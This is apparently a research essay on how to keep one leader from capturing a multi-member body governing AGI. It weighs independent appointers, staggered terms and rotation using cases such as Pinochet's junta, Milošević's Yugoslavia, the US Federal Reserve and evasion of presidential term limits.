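In September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende. The commanders of the army, navy and air force and the head of the national police, the Carabineros, formed a junta of four. Augusto Pinochet held the army's seat. Each seat belonged to a service, so a new commander would take it over. The junta was a multi-key body in which all four members had to agree, at least to make laws.

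Robert Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that Chile's junta remained a collective body throughout its sixteen and a half years, whereas most accounts treat Pinochet as a classic one-man dictator. Barros initially shared that view but changed his mind as he read the regime's internal records, including verbatim minutes of the junta's secret meetings, which a retired officer lent him.

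The central rule was Decree Law 527 of June 1974. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' 1985 *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* sets out the decree's terms. The junta could make laws and amend the constitution, but only by unanimous decision. Its president held executive power. The commanders had planned to rotate the presidency among the services, but they dropped the plan and Pinochet kept the post. The air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, opposed concentrating power in this way, but gave in after the navy and police commanders warned that the junta would otherwise split.

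The unanimity rule still gave Leigh a veto over legislation. In August 1975 he and Pinochet came close to an open clash, and Pinochet apparently gave way, according to *Intelligence Memorandum 0767/75*, a CIA assessment that the U.S. State Department later published. But Pinochet bypassed the committee by presenting the referendum of January 1978 as his own initiative. He called it without the consent of at least two of his colleagues, as the Transnational Institute's *Letelier Probe Threatens Pinochet Rule* recounts, and Leigh publicly called the idea stupid.

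Leigh later called for a timetable for returning to normal politics. Under the junta's rules, a member could leave only through death, resignation or permanent disability. On 24 July 1978, Pinochet and the other two commanders nevertheless declared Leigh "disqualified" and took away his seat and his command. The Michigan Daily (1978) carried an Associated Press report that Leigh had told diplomats this was a "flagrant" breach of the rules. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights later listed his departure as a resignation.

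The new air force commander was Fernando Matthei, Pinochet's health minister and the only air force officer in his cabinet. Matthei said that eight generals senior to him had resigned rather than replace Leigh. Air force officers could make trouble for Pinochet by resigning, but the service lost most of its senior command and could not save Leigh. Pinochet had needed the support of the navy and the police to remove him. An independent seat protected a member from the leader acting alone, but gave little protection once the other members sided with the leader.

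### What the junta restrained

Pinochet also wanted to hold both executive and legislative power himself. The navy and air force commanders opposed this, and Barros treats the 1980 constitution as the compromise that settled the dispute. The junta kept its lawmaking power and its unanimity rule.

The compromise gave Pinochet eight more years as president from March 1981. He left his seat on the junta to another army general, whom he could replace at any time. In October 1986 he gave the seat to Humberto Gordon, the loyal head of the secret police, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World* (1986). Through that seat, Pinochet could block any law or constitutional amendment. But he could not pass one without the navy, air force and police, and he needed the junta's agreement to appoint their commanders.

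To choose the next president, the commanders had to nominate a candidate unanimously, and voters would accept or reject that person in a plebiscite. If the commanders disagreed, the National Security Council would choose the candidate by simple majority. The council had eight members for this vote, including Pinochet, the army general he could replace, and a comptroller general he appointed with the junta's agreement. This weakened each commander's veto, because using it would move the decision to a body where Pinochet started with more votes.

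The commanders nominated Pinochet, and he lost the plebiscite of 5 October 1988. That night, before the government had conceded, Matthei told reporters that the opposition had won. He owed his seat to the removal of an independent colleague, yet he still acted independently of Pinochet, possibly because he commanded a service whose interests did not depend on who had appointed him.

### What it did not restrain

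The junta did very little to protect anyone outside it, and the regime carried out massive repression after the coup. Barros finds that when the commanders agreed, no court or constitutional rule could stop them. The four services had separate chains of command, but they had made the coup together and shared many enemies. Independent appointers can stop any one of them from dominating the others and still agree on how to treat everyone else.

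Pinochet also had powers he could use without anyone else's approval. Under the 1980 constitution, he could declare that internal peace was in danger and then, for renewable periods of six months, order arrests, expel people from the country and restrict meetings and the press. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded that power remained concentrated in the junta and especially in the president.

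That conclusion seems to contradict Barros, partly because the two considered different powers. The commission investigated what the government could do to Chileans, while Barros asked whether one commander could dictate laws to the others. The minutes strengthen his case on legislation because they record disagreements that nobody outside the regime could see in 1985. They are less reliable evidence of pressure applied outside the meetings.

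Barros's earlier article, *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001), adds that collective rule can be cohesive and long-lasting. Chile is thus an exception to the pattern Claus notes, in which collegial juntas end sooner than other dictatorships.

It is harder to say how much of the restraint came from the rule itself. Barros regards pluralism within the ruling group as the fundamental condition for such limits, and the Chilean services were separate long before they wrote down a unanimity rule. But Chile is one of the more informative cases because Pinochet grew much stronger after 1974, removed his most outspoken colleague and still could not legislate alone.

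### Serbia's four votes in Yugoslavia

Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, came to control half the votes in Yugoslavia's collective presidency by taking over governments that appointed its members. The presidency had eight members, one from each of the country's six republics and one each from Vojvodina and Kosovo, two autonomous provinces within Serbia. In 1988 and 1989, Milošević's supporters held mass protests that helped bring down the governments of Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro. His allies replaced them, which gave Serbia four of the eight votes without any change to the number of seats or the voting rules. Four votes could not pass a decision that needed a majority of five, but they could block one, as they did when a Croat was due to take over the chair in 1991. Serbia's 1990 constitution stripped the two provinces of their autonomy, but Serbia kept using their votes. The governments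 of Slovenia and Croatia resisted the campaign and kept control of their seats. In terms of the calculation above, one political movement captured three supposedly separate appointers in about a year. Having their own territory and government did not protect them, because Milošević could replace the people who ran those governments.

### Courts with several appointers

Many constitutions divide the seats on a court between branches of government for the same reason. Chile's 1980 constitution created a seven-member Constitutional Tribunal. The Supreme Court filled three seats with its own judges, the National Security Council appointed two lawyers, and the president and the junta appointed one member each.

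The tribunal had four appointers, and Pinochet had some influence over three of them. He made one appointment himself, he chaired the National Security Council, which was another appointer, and his army general could veto the junta's choice. But chairing the council did not let him dictate its vote, so he could not name a majority of the tribunal on his own. The three Supreme Court judges could not form a majority by themselves either.

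The tribunal proved more independent than its composition suggested. In 1985 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights described its main powers as very limited. Barros, whose account runs to the end of the regime, found that it had full powers to uphold the constitution against the junta. The tribunal had to review the basic laws that put the constitution into effect, so it had a say in the rules for the 1988 plebiscite. In September 1985 it required an electoral court to oversee that vote, although the junta's bill would have delayed the court's work until later elections.

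The tribunal had no troops, so it depended on the commanders to obey its rulings. Barros argues that the division between the services helped secure the constitution even when it constrained the regime. No single commander could change the rules when he disliked a ruling. Split appointment may have made the judges more willing to rule against the government, but the balance of power among the services probably did more to get their rulings obeyed.

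South Korea's Constitutional Court shows how one person can undermine split appointment by withholding a signature. The court has nine seats and needs six votes to remove a president. The president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three judges, but the president formally appoints all nine. In December 2024, while the court was considering the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol, an acting president refused to appoint three judges whom the Assembly had chosen. Only six judges remained, so a single dissent could have kept Yoon in office. Another acting president soon filled two of the seats, and in April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon.

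The charter of an AGI body could avoid this problem by letting each appointer's choice take office on a fixed date without anyone else's approval. It could also base the threshold on the total number of seats, so that a leader could not gain control by leaving seats empty. Vacancies would still make it easier to block a decision, as the Korean case demonstrates.

The record of these courts does not show that split appointment usually reduces capture. A fair test would compare courts where rulers had similar power but different numbers of appointers chose the judges. Such comparisons are difficult because countries tend to divide appointments when power is already divided.

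### National seats on an AGI body

An international AGI body would have appointers with territory, budgets and armed forces of their own. They would still be weak checks on the largest member if they depended on it for protection or access to technology. This is a pressing concern for the body proposed in Intelsat for AGI, which would have an American majority. The proposal tries to address the problem by including founders that could cut off chip supplies. Forethought also suggests that the non-American democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, so that they can check it more effectively.

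The coalition could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, bar its citizens from working on American projects, or close its markets to American AI. These threats could give it considerable influence while the US was still building AGI. They could become less effective afterwards, because ending chip sales doesn't disable the chips already sold. Forethought lists guaranteed chip supplies and expanded production among the benefits that might persuade the US to join the project, but each guarantee would leave the coalition with less to withhold later.

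Most of the proposed founders also rely on American defence guarantees. A threat to withdraw protection could therefore pressure several governments in the same week. This threat is the common event in the calculation, and it would not require a coup or replacing any government.

For a major decision, the US would need five of the other eight founders. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of giving way on a decision it opposed, the US would get all five about 1 per cent of the time. If dependence raised that chance to 50 per cent, the US would succeed 36 per cent of the time. Shared pressure could raise the figure further. These are not forecasts, but they show why having nine founders does not guarantee nine independent decisions.

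A coalition would help the smaller members resist such pressure, but it could also make their votes easier to capture. If seven governments agreed to vote as the eighth directed, a leader who won over that one government would gain all eight votes. The eight governments could avoid this by bargaining together over the treaty's terms but voting separately once the project began.

Independent seats would be more useful if each came with something that stayed valuable after AGI arrived, perhaps physical control of some of the computing power the project needs every day. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power outside the US, which might give the host countries a position more like the Chilean navy's than the comptroller general's. But local control would give them little leverage if American staff operated the sites or the project could run well enough on the American half.

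Founders that depend on different things would also be harder to pressure all at once. A country outside the American alliance system could refuse when an ally could not safely do so. But Washington might be least willing to admit such a country, and adding a rival with an authoritarian government would bring its own risks. There is no obvious way to get the full benefit of independence from a group chosen mainly because its members already trust and rely on one another.

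Even a well-balanced group of founders could agree to use AGI at the expense of everyone else. Forethought acknowledges that its proposed membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Chile's junta is an extreme example of a governing body whose internal equality did little for people outside it. Protecting outsiders would require limits that the key-holders could not agree among themselves to waive.

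### Grade: mixed

The grade for independent appointers is *mixed*. They can stop a leader from taking full control if enough of them to block a decision have power bases that the leader cannot take over or cut off. Chile's junta met this condition for legislation, but not for the powers Pinochet exercised alone. Yugoslavia's presidency stopped meeting it when Serbia took control of three other appointers. Separate appointers are worth requiring for an AGI body, but a seat should count as independent only if its appointer could safely refuse the strongest member.

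## Staggered terms

Some bodies have only one realistic appointer, like the president in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for an expert board. Staggered terms limit how quickly that person can fill the body. If all nine terms end on the same day, whoever makes the appointments that day can choose every member. If one term ends each year, the appointer has to wait for each seat, and an election, a scandal or a quarrel with allies may come first.

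### The time needed to gain control

In a body of n seats with terms of T years and evenly spaced vacancies, one seat falls vacant every T/n years. Gaining k seats therefore takes about

k × T/n years

With nine seats and nine-year terms, a leader gains one seat a year. It takes four years to gain the four seats needed to block and six years to reach a threshold of six. The wait is up to a year shorter if a term is about to end when the leader arrives. A chair who already holds a key needs one seat fewer, and so can block after three years and take control after five.

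The formula assumes that the leader starts without allies on the body. Inherited allies reduce the number of seats the leader needs, but their terms expire too, and refilling an ally's seat does not increase the leader's total.

Charter drafters can use the formula to choose term lengths. Terms must last longer than about n × L/k years to keep an appointer who serves at most L years from filling k seats. If a president can serve for eight years, a nine-seat body needs terms of more than 12 years to protect a threshold of six. Keeping the president below the blocking number would take terms of more than 18 years.

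If Hastings-Woodhouse's board copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five seats and five-year terms, a president could fill two seats in two years, enough to block a two-thirds vote, and four seats in four years, enough to win one. The limit on members from one party would restrict the choice of nominees, but a president could still fill four seats in a single term. Ten-year terms would double these periods to four and eight years.

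### How a leader can shorten the wait

These figures hold only if members serve their full terms and the number of seats stays the same. For the nine-seat body, the wait changes as follows:

| What happens | Years to a blocking number | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All members serve nine years | 4 | 6 |
| Members leave after six years on average | 2.7 | 4 |
| The leader dismisses two members on arrival | 2 | 4 |
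| The leader adds six seats, and the threshold rises to ten of fifteen | 0 | 4 |
| The leader can dismiss anyone at will | 0 | 0 |

The second row uses the average length of service in place of T. The third row assumes that the two dismissed members had years left to serve, because dismissing someone whose term is about to end saves little time. In the enlarged body, the six new members are enough to block a decision, and four more appointed to ordinary vacancies would bring them to the threshold. If the threshold stayed at six while the body grew to fifteen, the new members could take control on their first day.

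### The Federal Reserve's design

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a seven-member Board of Governors. The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve 14-year terms, and one term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. The Federal Reserve says the long, staggered terms are meant to help insulate the board.

Under the formula, a president fills one seat every two years and gains a four-seat majority after eight years. The actual wait is slightly shorter. Presidents take office in January of an odd-numbered year, so the first four vacancies come about one, three, five and seven years later. A one-term president should therefore fill two seats, and a two-term president should gain a majority with about a year left in office.

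The Federal Reserve also specifies that each governor's term ends on its statutory date, regardless of when the governor was sworn in. Someone who replaces a governor halfway through a term serves only the remaining years. Without this rule, if several governors resigned at about the same time, their replacements would start 14-year terms that would later end together.

### How fast the board actually turns over

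Governors seldom stay for 14 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) calculates that governors since 1936 have stayed for 6.8 years on average, with a median of 5.2. Using 6.8 years in the formula cuts the wait for four seats from eight years to 3.9.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What if Another Federal Reserve Board Vacancy Opens Before 2017?* found a similar pace in 2015. About one governor leaves in a typical year, twice the rate the staggered terms were designed to produce. Most governors inherit the remainder of someone else's term. Many are academics who would lose tenure if they were away from their universities for more than two or three years. The chair and vice chair hold those posts for terms of only four years, and have often left the board when those terms ended.

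President Jimmy Carter had four appointees on the Federal Reserve's board by July 1979, two and a half years into his presidency, according to service dates listed by the Congressional Research Service. At the designed pace, that would have taken about seven years. But these appointments did not give him an obedient central bank. Under Paul Volcker, whom Carter chose as chair that summer, the Fed raised interest rates sharply, and they were still very high when Carter lost the 1980 election. The formula measures how long a leader needs to choose members, which is the same as the time to capture only if those members do as they are told.

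### The pressure on the Fed since 2025

President Trump has openly wanted lower interest rates and more allies on the Federal Reserve Board. Nearly two years into his second term, he had gained one seat, which Adriana Kugler left a few months before her term was due to expire in January 2026. Trump gave it to an adviser, Stephen Miran, and then to Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026 and can remain a governor until 2040. Two governors he appointed in his first term were still serving, so he had chosen three of the seven.

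A fourth seat would normally have opened in May 2026, when Jerome Powell's time as chair ended. Powell stayed on as a governor, which he may do until January 2028. AP's *Unorthodox leadership change at the Fed* (2026) reports that no former chair had done so for almost five decades. He decided to stay during a criminal investigation into his testimony about a building renovation. CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed governor* reports that a judge had quashed the subpoenas after finding that they were meant to harass Powell into cutting rates or resigning. Prosecutors deny trying to intimidate him. Powell told reporters that he was "literally staying because of the actions that have been taken".

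Since August 2025, Trump has also tried to dismiss Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud that she denies. Her term runs until 2038, and the courts have so far kept her in office. Removing her would give Trump a chance at a majority without waiting for Powell's term to end.

The delay has already outlasted the Senate majority that confirmed Warsh. After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, Irwin (2026) expected the new Senate to block any nominee it considered too close to the administration (*Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*). A governor can stay after a term expires until a successor takes office, so Powell might remain beyond January 2028 if the Senate confirmed nobody.

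This is stronger evidence than a long period in which no president tried to take over. But staggering worked together with protection from dismissal, a second body that had to approve appointments, and Powell's decision to break with custom by staying. If he had left in May, Trump could have nominated a fourth governor while his own party still controlled the Senate.

### Interest rates and the regional banks

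The committee that sets interest rates has 12 votes, seven for the board's governors and five for presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks, most of whom take turns voting. Appointing a majority of the board therefore does not give a U.S. president a majority of the committee. To get one through appointments alone, he would have to fill all seven board seats, which would take about 14 years if seats opened only on schedule.

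The regional presidents' terms create a possible shortcut to control. Their boards of directors choose them, subject to approval by the governors in Washington. According to Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?*, their five-year terms all expire at the end of February in years ending in one or six. Four like-minded governors could therefore try to refuse renewal to all 12 at once. The board has never replaced a regional president, and in December 2025 all seven governors agreed to renew every president except one who was retiring. An AGI body should stagger the terms of any voting officials whom the key-holders approve.

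### Evidence from regulatory commissions

Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, examined 12 American regulatory commissions from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's. They recorded how long presidents took to gain control across 90 combinations of president and commission. They had expected rapid turnover to make the legal limits almost meaningless.

Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of a commission's members, and did so in about 90 per cent of cases. A five-member commission with seven-year terms, such as the Federal Trade Commission, should take about 50 months to gain three new members. Shorter terms on some other commissions explain part of the difference, so the comparison is rough.

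Presidents needed only nine or ten months to gain a majority from their own party, because they inherited some members from it. When the presidency changed parties, it took 13 or 14 months. Outgoing presidents tend to give their own supporters the longest remaining terms, so the terms that expire first often belong to members of the incoming president's party. The new president must then fill those seats just to keep the party's existing share. Opposition members also stayed longer after a change of party, leaving about four and a half months before their terms ended on average, compared with 11 months for members of the new president's party.

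Presidents have had to wait longer for a majority on these commissions as the parties have become more polarized, partly because the Senate takes longer to confirm nominees. But polarization also makes members more loyal to their party, so a president gains more influence once a majority is in place. Devins and Lewis conclude that the legal limits delay control, but that presidents with a majority now have more influence over these commissions than ever. They did not compare staggered commissions with similar unstaggered ones, so their figures do not show how much of the delay comes from staggering.

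Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, studied 684 members of 11 commissions and found that the delay may be shrinking. Members other than the chair served an average of 6.0 years in the 1980s but only 3.9 in the 2010s. On a five-seat commission, that change would cut the wait for three seats to open from 3.6 years to 2.3.

Feinstein and Zaring's result seems to conflict with Devins and Lewis's finding that members were staying closer to the end of their terms. But Devins and Lewis measured how much of an appointed term remained when a member left, while Feinstein and Zaring measured total years of service. Both trends could occur together if more members took over unfinished terms or fewer won reappointment. The studies also cover different commissions and periods.

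Feinstein and Zaring suspect that members leave partly because chairs have become so dominant. At many commissions the chair decides what comes to a vote, hires the staff and controls the budget. One chair of the Federal Communications Commission barred career staff from speaking to other members without permission. A president who can choose the chair immediately may therefore gain a great deal of influence before any other seat falls vacant, and staggered terms don't prevent this.

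### Company boards and the cost of delay

Many American companies have divided their boards into three groups and let shareholders elect one group each year. On a nine-seat board, someone trying to take over the company can win only three seats at the first election and has to wait another year for a majority.

Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile takeover bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. They counted a staggered board as effective only if a bidder could not get around it by dismissing directors without cause or adding seats. An effective staggered board raised the chance that a target company would stay independent from 34 to 61 per cent. It also reduced shareholders' returns by about 8 to 10 per cent in the nine months after a bid, because higher offers did not make up for the bids that failed.

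Those companies differed in other ways, and later researchers have disputed whether staggered boards reduce a company's value in the long run. There is stronger evidence that staggering makes takeovers harder. The same delay protects a poor manager from a bidder who would run the company better.

An AGI body would face this problem if its members were incompetent or already under one person's control. Suppose a founder filled all nine seats with loyal followers, and a reforming successor then filled one seat a year. The founder's group would keep at least six votes for the first three years and could block decisions until the sixth vacancy. Devins and Lewis excluded founding presidents from their calculations because those presidents had made all the initial appointments. A new body therefore needs several appointers for its first members, even if it will later have only one appointer. It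 should also give those members terms of different lengths, perhaps assigned by lot so that the founder cannot reserve the longest terms for close allies.

### Adding seats to a court

A government can fill some seats without waiting for terms to end by adding new ones, as Hungary's did. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which elects the judges of the Constitutional Court. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats itself. By 2013 judges chosen under Fidesz formed a majority.

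Judges then served nine-year terms. If the 11 terms had been evenly spaced, a new government would have needed about 4.9 years to choose six judges. In the enlarged court it needed eight, but it got four at once and would have needed about 3.3 years to choose the other four. Hungary's terms were not evenly spaced, so these figures only illustrate how much time enlargement can save.

The same government lowered the compulsory retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the change in November 2012, but by then successors held many of the posts.

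Franklin Roosevelt tried to enlarge the US Supreme Court in 1937 after it had ruled against him several times, including by barring him from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy. Congress refused, even though his party had large majorities in both chambers. Unlike Orbán, who had the votes to change the rules alone, Roosevelt needed the votes of legislators who were willing to oppose him.

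An AGI charter could require the consent of several independent bodies to change the number of seats. It could also make new seats open one at a time, at the usual rate, so that enlarging the body would not suddenly give the leader more power. Neither rule would help much if the leader could amend the charter alone.

### What staggering cannot do

Staggered terms do not stop sitting members from changing sides. A leader who wins over four members of a nine-seat body with bribes, threats or promises has a blocking number without filling a vacancy. The prospect of reappointment can make this easier, because a member whose term is about to end has a reason to please the appointer. Fed governors who have completed a full term cannot serve another, but those who joined partway through someone else's term may seek a full one.

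Staggering also fails if the leader can dismiss members at will. Presidents can now do so at most American commissions, though not at the Fed, after a Supreme Court ruling summarized in Jones Day's *SCOTUS*. Before that, much of the delay rested on custom. Presidents of both parties usually replaced members gradually as their terms expired and often renominated incumbents, according to Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*. Devins (2026) argues in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies* that political bargaining matters more than agency design or court doctrine on dismissal. The Fed's recent experience partly supports him, because the Senate's willingness to reject nominees may decide who gains a majority. But the staggered terms determined how many seats were available before the Senate changed hands.

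Staggering adds little if every seat has a different appointer, because no appointer can gain more than one seat however the terms are arranged. It would add even less to Intelsat for AGI, where governments could presumably recall their delegates at any time.

The exception is a crisis that puts several appointers under one person's control at once. If members cannot be recalled early, staggered terms would force that person to keep control of the appointers for years before their new appointees filled enough seats. This could reduce the danger from such a crisis, which accounted for most of the risk in the earlier calculation about independent appointers, but only if the sitting members withstood the crisis themselves.

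### Grade: mixed

The grade for staggered terms is *mixed*. The Fed and the regulatory commissions provide good evidence that staggered terms slow an appointer down, but early departures often cut the delay by half or more. The rule works only while members are willing to stay, the leader cannot dismiss them at will, and the number of seats is hard to change. When it works, it gives other institutions a few years to respond, which may be too few or too many if AI is advancing quickly. A body with a single appointer should have staggered terms, with end dates that stay fixed when a member resigns early.

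## Rotation and limits on length of service

Even with staggered terms, one person can chair a body for decades, until no colleague remains who has worked under anyone else. Three rules address this, and a charter can adopt any or all of them. Rotation passes the chair to another member after a fixed period, and the previous chair stays on as an ordinary key-holder. A limit on service makes members leave after a set number of years. A bar on reappointment gives each member a single term. Switzerland changes its president every year but lets the seven members of its government serve for as long as parliament re-elects them. The European Central Bank's six executive board members each get one eight-year term, and the president can preside for all eight years.

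### What a leader loses under each rule

Rotating the chair keeps any one person from controlling the agenda for long, which matters even if every member votes independently. Suppose nine key-holders, in three groups of three, must choose between releasing an AI system to everyone, releasing it to a few users, and delaying its release.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
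| A | Full release | Limited release | Delay |
| B | Limited release | Delay | Full release |
| C | Delay | Full release | Limited release |

Six of the nine members prefer full release to limited release, six prefer limited release to delay, and six prefer delay to full release. With a threshold of six, a chair who puts the options to a vote in pairs can get any of the three results by choosing the order. A chair who wants full release starts with limited release against delay. Limited release wins, then loses to full release. A chair who wants delay starts with full release against limited release. Full release wins, then loses to delay. This works only if members vote for what they prefer at each stage without thinking ahead. Rotation leaves this power with the chair but prevents one person from using it for years.

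A limit on service gives a leader less time to build a following. Ignacio Arana Araya explains on the *Journal of Politics* blog that leaders who stay for long periods make more appointments to the bureaucracy, the courts and the military, and so build loyalty there. Under the formula for staggered terms, a chair who holds one key and influences every appointment can block a nine-seat body with nine-year terms after three years, so the chair should serve for less than three years. On a five-member board with five-year terms and a blocking number of two, the chair would have to leave within a year, so such a board would do better to keep the chair out of appointments.

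A bar on reappointment gives members less reason to plan on staying permanently. It also gives them less reason to please whoever appointed them, since they cannot get a second term. They may still want to please a future employer, which for an AGI body could be one of the companies it oversees.

Colleagues also behave differently when they know that a leader will leave office. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, speculate that autocrats adopt term limits partly to show potential rivals that they may get a turn. A rival who expects a turn has less reason to fight for the post now.

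### How often leaders obey

Most of the evidence comes from presidents rather than committee members. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins examined 352 leaders since 1875 who reached the end of their permitted time in office. Of these, 89 tried to stay longer and 71 succeeded. Fifteen of the 160 leaders who took office in democracies overstayed (9 per cent), compared with 56 of the other 192 (29 per cent).

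Later studies report slightly more attempts. Arana Araya reports that 221 presidents in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Asia faced the end of their terms between 1975 and 2018, and that 30 per cent tried to extend their stay. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) finds that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term since 2000 tried to stay in office, and that about a third of those attempts failed.

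Some leaders probably obey term limits because they expect that an attempt to stay would fail, rather than because they respect the rule. Others step down on time but try to keep control through someone else. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, handed the presidency to his vice-president in 1938 and later took it back. Vladimir Putin spent four years as prime minister while Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency. Putin's success is not typical, however. Versteeg and colleagues find that two-thirds of the leaders who tried this method failed.

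Leaders seldom defy a term limit openly. In the 71 successful cases of evasion identified by Ginsburg and colleagues, 29 leaders amended the constitution and 27 replaced it. Versteeg and colleagues report that 40 per cent of attempts at amendment since 2000 have failed, but that writing a new constitution and claiming that earlier terms no longer count has worked every time. A ban on amending the limit does not prevent this. The 2016 constitution of the Central African Republic prohibited any change to its two-term limit, but a referendum removed the limit in 2023, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies.

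An AGI body could face the same manoeuvre. If the founders of Intelsat for AGI added term limits to their interim treaty, the "definitive arrangements" that replaced it might reset everyone's length of service to zero. To prevent this, the charter could count service under earlier versions towards the limit. It could also apply any longer term only to future members. Bolivia's constitution of 1880 had a similar rule.

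Courts have rarely protected these limits. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that halted an attempt to evade them, Colombia's, which in 2010 stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Courts helped the incumbent in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, demonstrations, opposition in the senate and diplomatic pressure led Joseph Kabila to step down in 2019, two years late, according to NDI's *Holding the Line*.

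The governments and other bodies that appoint an AGI committee's members would have to enforce its term limits, perhaps with the staff who carry out its orders, because the committee could not count on public protest if its chair stayed an extra year. Cryptography can help a little. When a member leaves, the body can issue new key shares that do not combine with the old ones. But if six people have kept their shares from the same earlier set, they can still rebuild the key, so the body would also need to re-encrypt the model's weights with a new key and destroy the old copies.

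Some leaders are also more likely than others to challenge a term limit. Arana Araya asked experts to rate the personalities of Latin American presidents who governed between 1945 and 2012. He estimates that the least dominant presidents had a 0.2 per cent chance of trying to relax their term limits, and the most dominant a 16.3 per cent chance. The chance was 1.4 per cent for the most politically experienced presidents and 9 per cent for those with no political experience. The experts may have rated some presidents as dominant because they remembered them trying to stay in office. Even so, the results suggest a risk in rotation, which eventually gives every member the chair, including the most domineering.

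### A leaving date without a successor

A limit on service sets when a leader must go but does not settle who comes next. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng argues that rules restrain autocrats when they shift real power to identifiable rivals, and illustrates this with Tanzania and Guinea. After independence, both countries had a single ruling party, a legislature and regular elections. Tanzania also adopted a two-term limit and made the vice-president the successor if the president died or became incapacitated. Its presidents regularly filled the senior cabinet posts and seldom changed the vice-president, so other politicians could see who was next in line.

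Guinea's constitution had no term limit or clear line of succession. Its president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, left the post of prime minister empty for more than half his time in office. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before his party had settled on a successor, then dissolved the party and the legislature. Tanzania's founding president, Julius Nyerere, retired the following year, and power passed quickly to the successor he had chosen.

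The comparison can't separate the effects of the term limit and the succession rule, because Tanzania had both and Guinea had neither. Nyerere had also led the country for more than two decades, so the limit mainly bound his successors. Meng's wider analysis covers 46 African countries from independence to 2010. Wescott (2021), reviewing *Constraining Dictatorship*, reports that countries with constitutional succession rules were much more likely to have peaceful handovers, while term limits mattered much less because they did not specify a successor.

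Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, explains the difference by dividing a handover into two problems. The outgoing leader must be able to leave safely, with less risk of a coup while still in office, and the successor must be strong enough to take over. Naming a successor helps with both, because ambitious colleagues can wait their turn in an orderly succession and know whom to support when the leader leaves.

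These results concern peaceful handovers rather than restraint on rulers, and a regime can pass smoothly from one dominant ruler to the next. Term limits can still be useful without naming an heir, because they set a regular timetable for succession, as Carbone and Cassani (2023) note in *Africa's Lame Ducks*. For a committee, rotation in a fixed order sets both the date of each handover and the successor. If the charter says that member four takes the chair from member three on 1 March, colleagues can insist that member three leave without first agreeing on a successor.

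### Letting a leader come back

Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that constitutions should often require leaders to leave office temporarily rather than permanently. A president who can never return has a strong reason to break the rule, because obeying it means giving up the office for good. If the constitution bars only consecutive terms, a president who leaves on time still has a chance of winning the office again.

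A simple calculation shows why this might work. Let V be the value of another term, q the chance that an attempt to stay succeeds, and c the cost to the leader if it fails. Let r be the chance of returning later, reduced to allow for the wait. If a failed attempt ends any hope of returning, leaving is the better choice when

c > V × (q − r)/(1 − q)

Suppose two attempts in three succeed. Under a lifetime bar, r is zero, so to be deterred, the leader must stand to lose more than twice the value of another term if the attempt fails. If a former leader instead has a 40 per cent chance of returning, and the wait makes that chance worth a fifth less, r is 32 per cent and the required loss falls to just over the value of one term. A temporary bar can therefore hold even when the leader's opponents are weaker.

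In Latin American elections between 1998 and 2006, former presidents who ran won about 40 per cent of the time, compared with between 83 and 90 per cent for sitting presidents. Dixon and Landau use these figures to argue that even a temporary absence from office helps, because it removes most of the incumbent's advantage and gives other leaders time to emerge.

Dixon and Landau's most striking example is Ecuador, whose legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2015. After street protests, President Rafael Correa accepted that the change would take effect only after the 2017 election. He left office and supported his ally Lenín Moreno, apparently expecting to return. Moreno soon turned against him and held a referendum that restored the limits and blocked Correa's return. Dixon and Landau also point to Brazil, which bars only a third consecutive term and has seen no serious attempt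 to loosen the rule despite two impeachments.

Dixon and Landau admit that these examples are not a proper test. Few countries bar only immediate re-election, and many other things affect whether a president tries to stay. Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia all had such a bar until Hugo Chávez, Correa and Evo Morales brought in new constitutions that allowed immediate re-election. Dixon and Landau reply that those constitutions had wider aims. Correa's experience also weakens their argument, because a president who remembers what Moreno did will be less confident of returning. The political scientist John Carey, whom they cite, prefers a permanent bar, because a leader who hopes to come back has a reason to keep anyone else in the party from becoming too strong.

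The case for a temporary bar on serving again is stronger for a committee's chair than for a president. A former chair keeps a key and a vote and can still see what the successor is doing, so the chair gives up less by leaving than a president does. But if AI is advancing quickly, the chair may believe that the next two years will decide everything, and the chance to serve again in ten years would then matter very little to them.

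### Switzerland, Mexico and Argentina

The Swiss parliament elects one of the seven federal councillors as president for a year, and the constitution bars anyone from serving two years in a row. By custom, the office rotates by seniority. The president chairs meetings and represents the country but cannot give orders to the other six, and still runs a government department. Long membership has not led to domination either. Karl Schenk sat on the council for 31 years in the nineteenth century and was president six times without gaining control of it. But because the presidency carries so little power, hardly anyone has had a reason to try to keep it.

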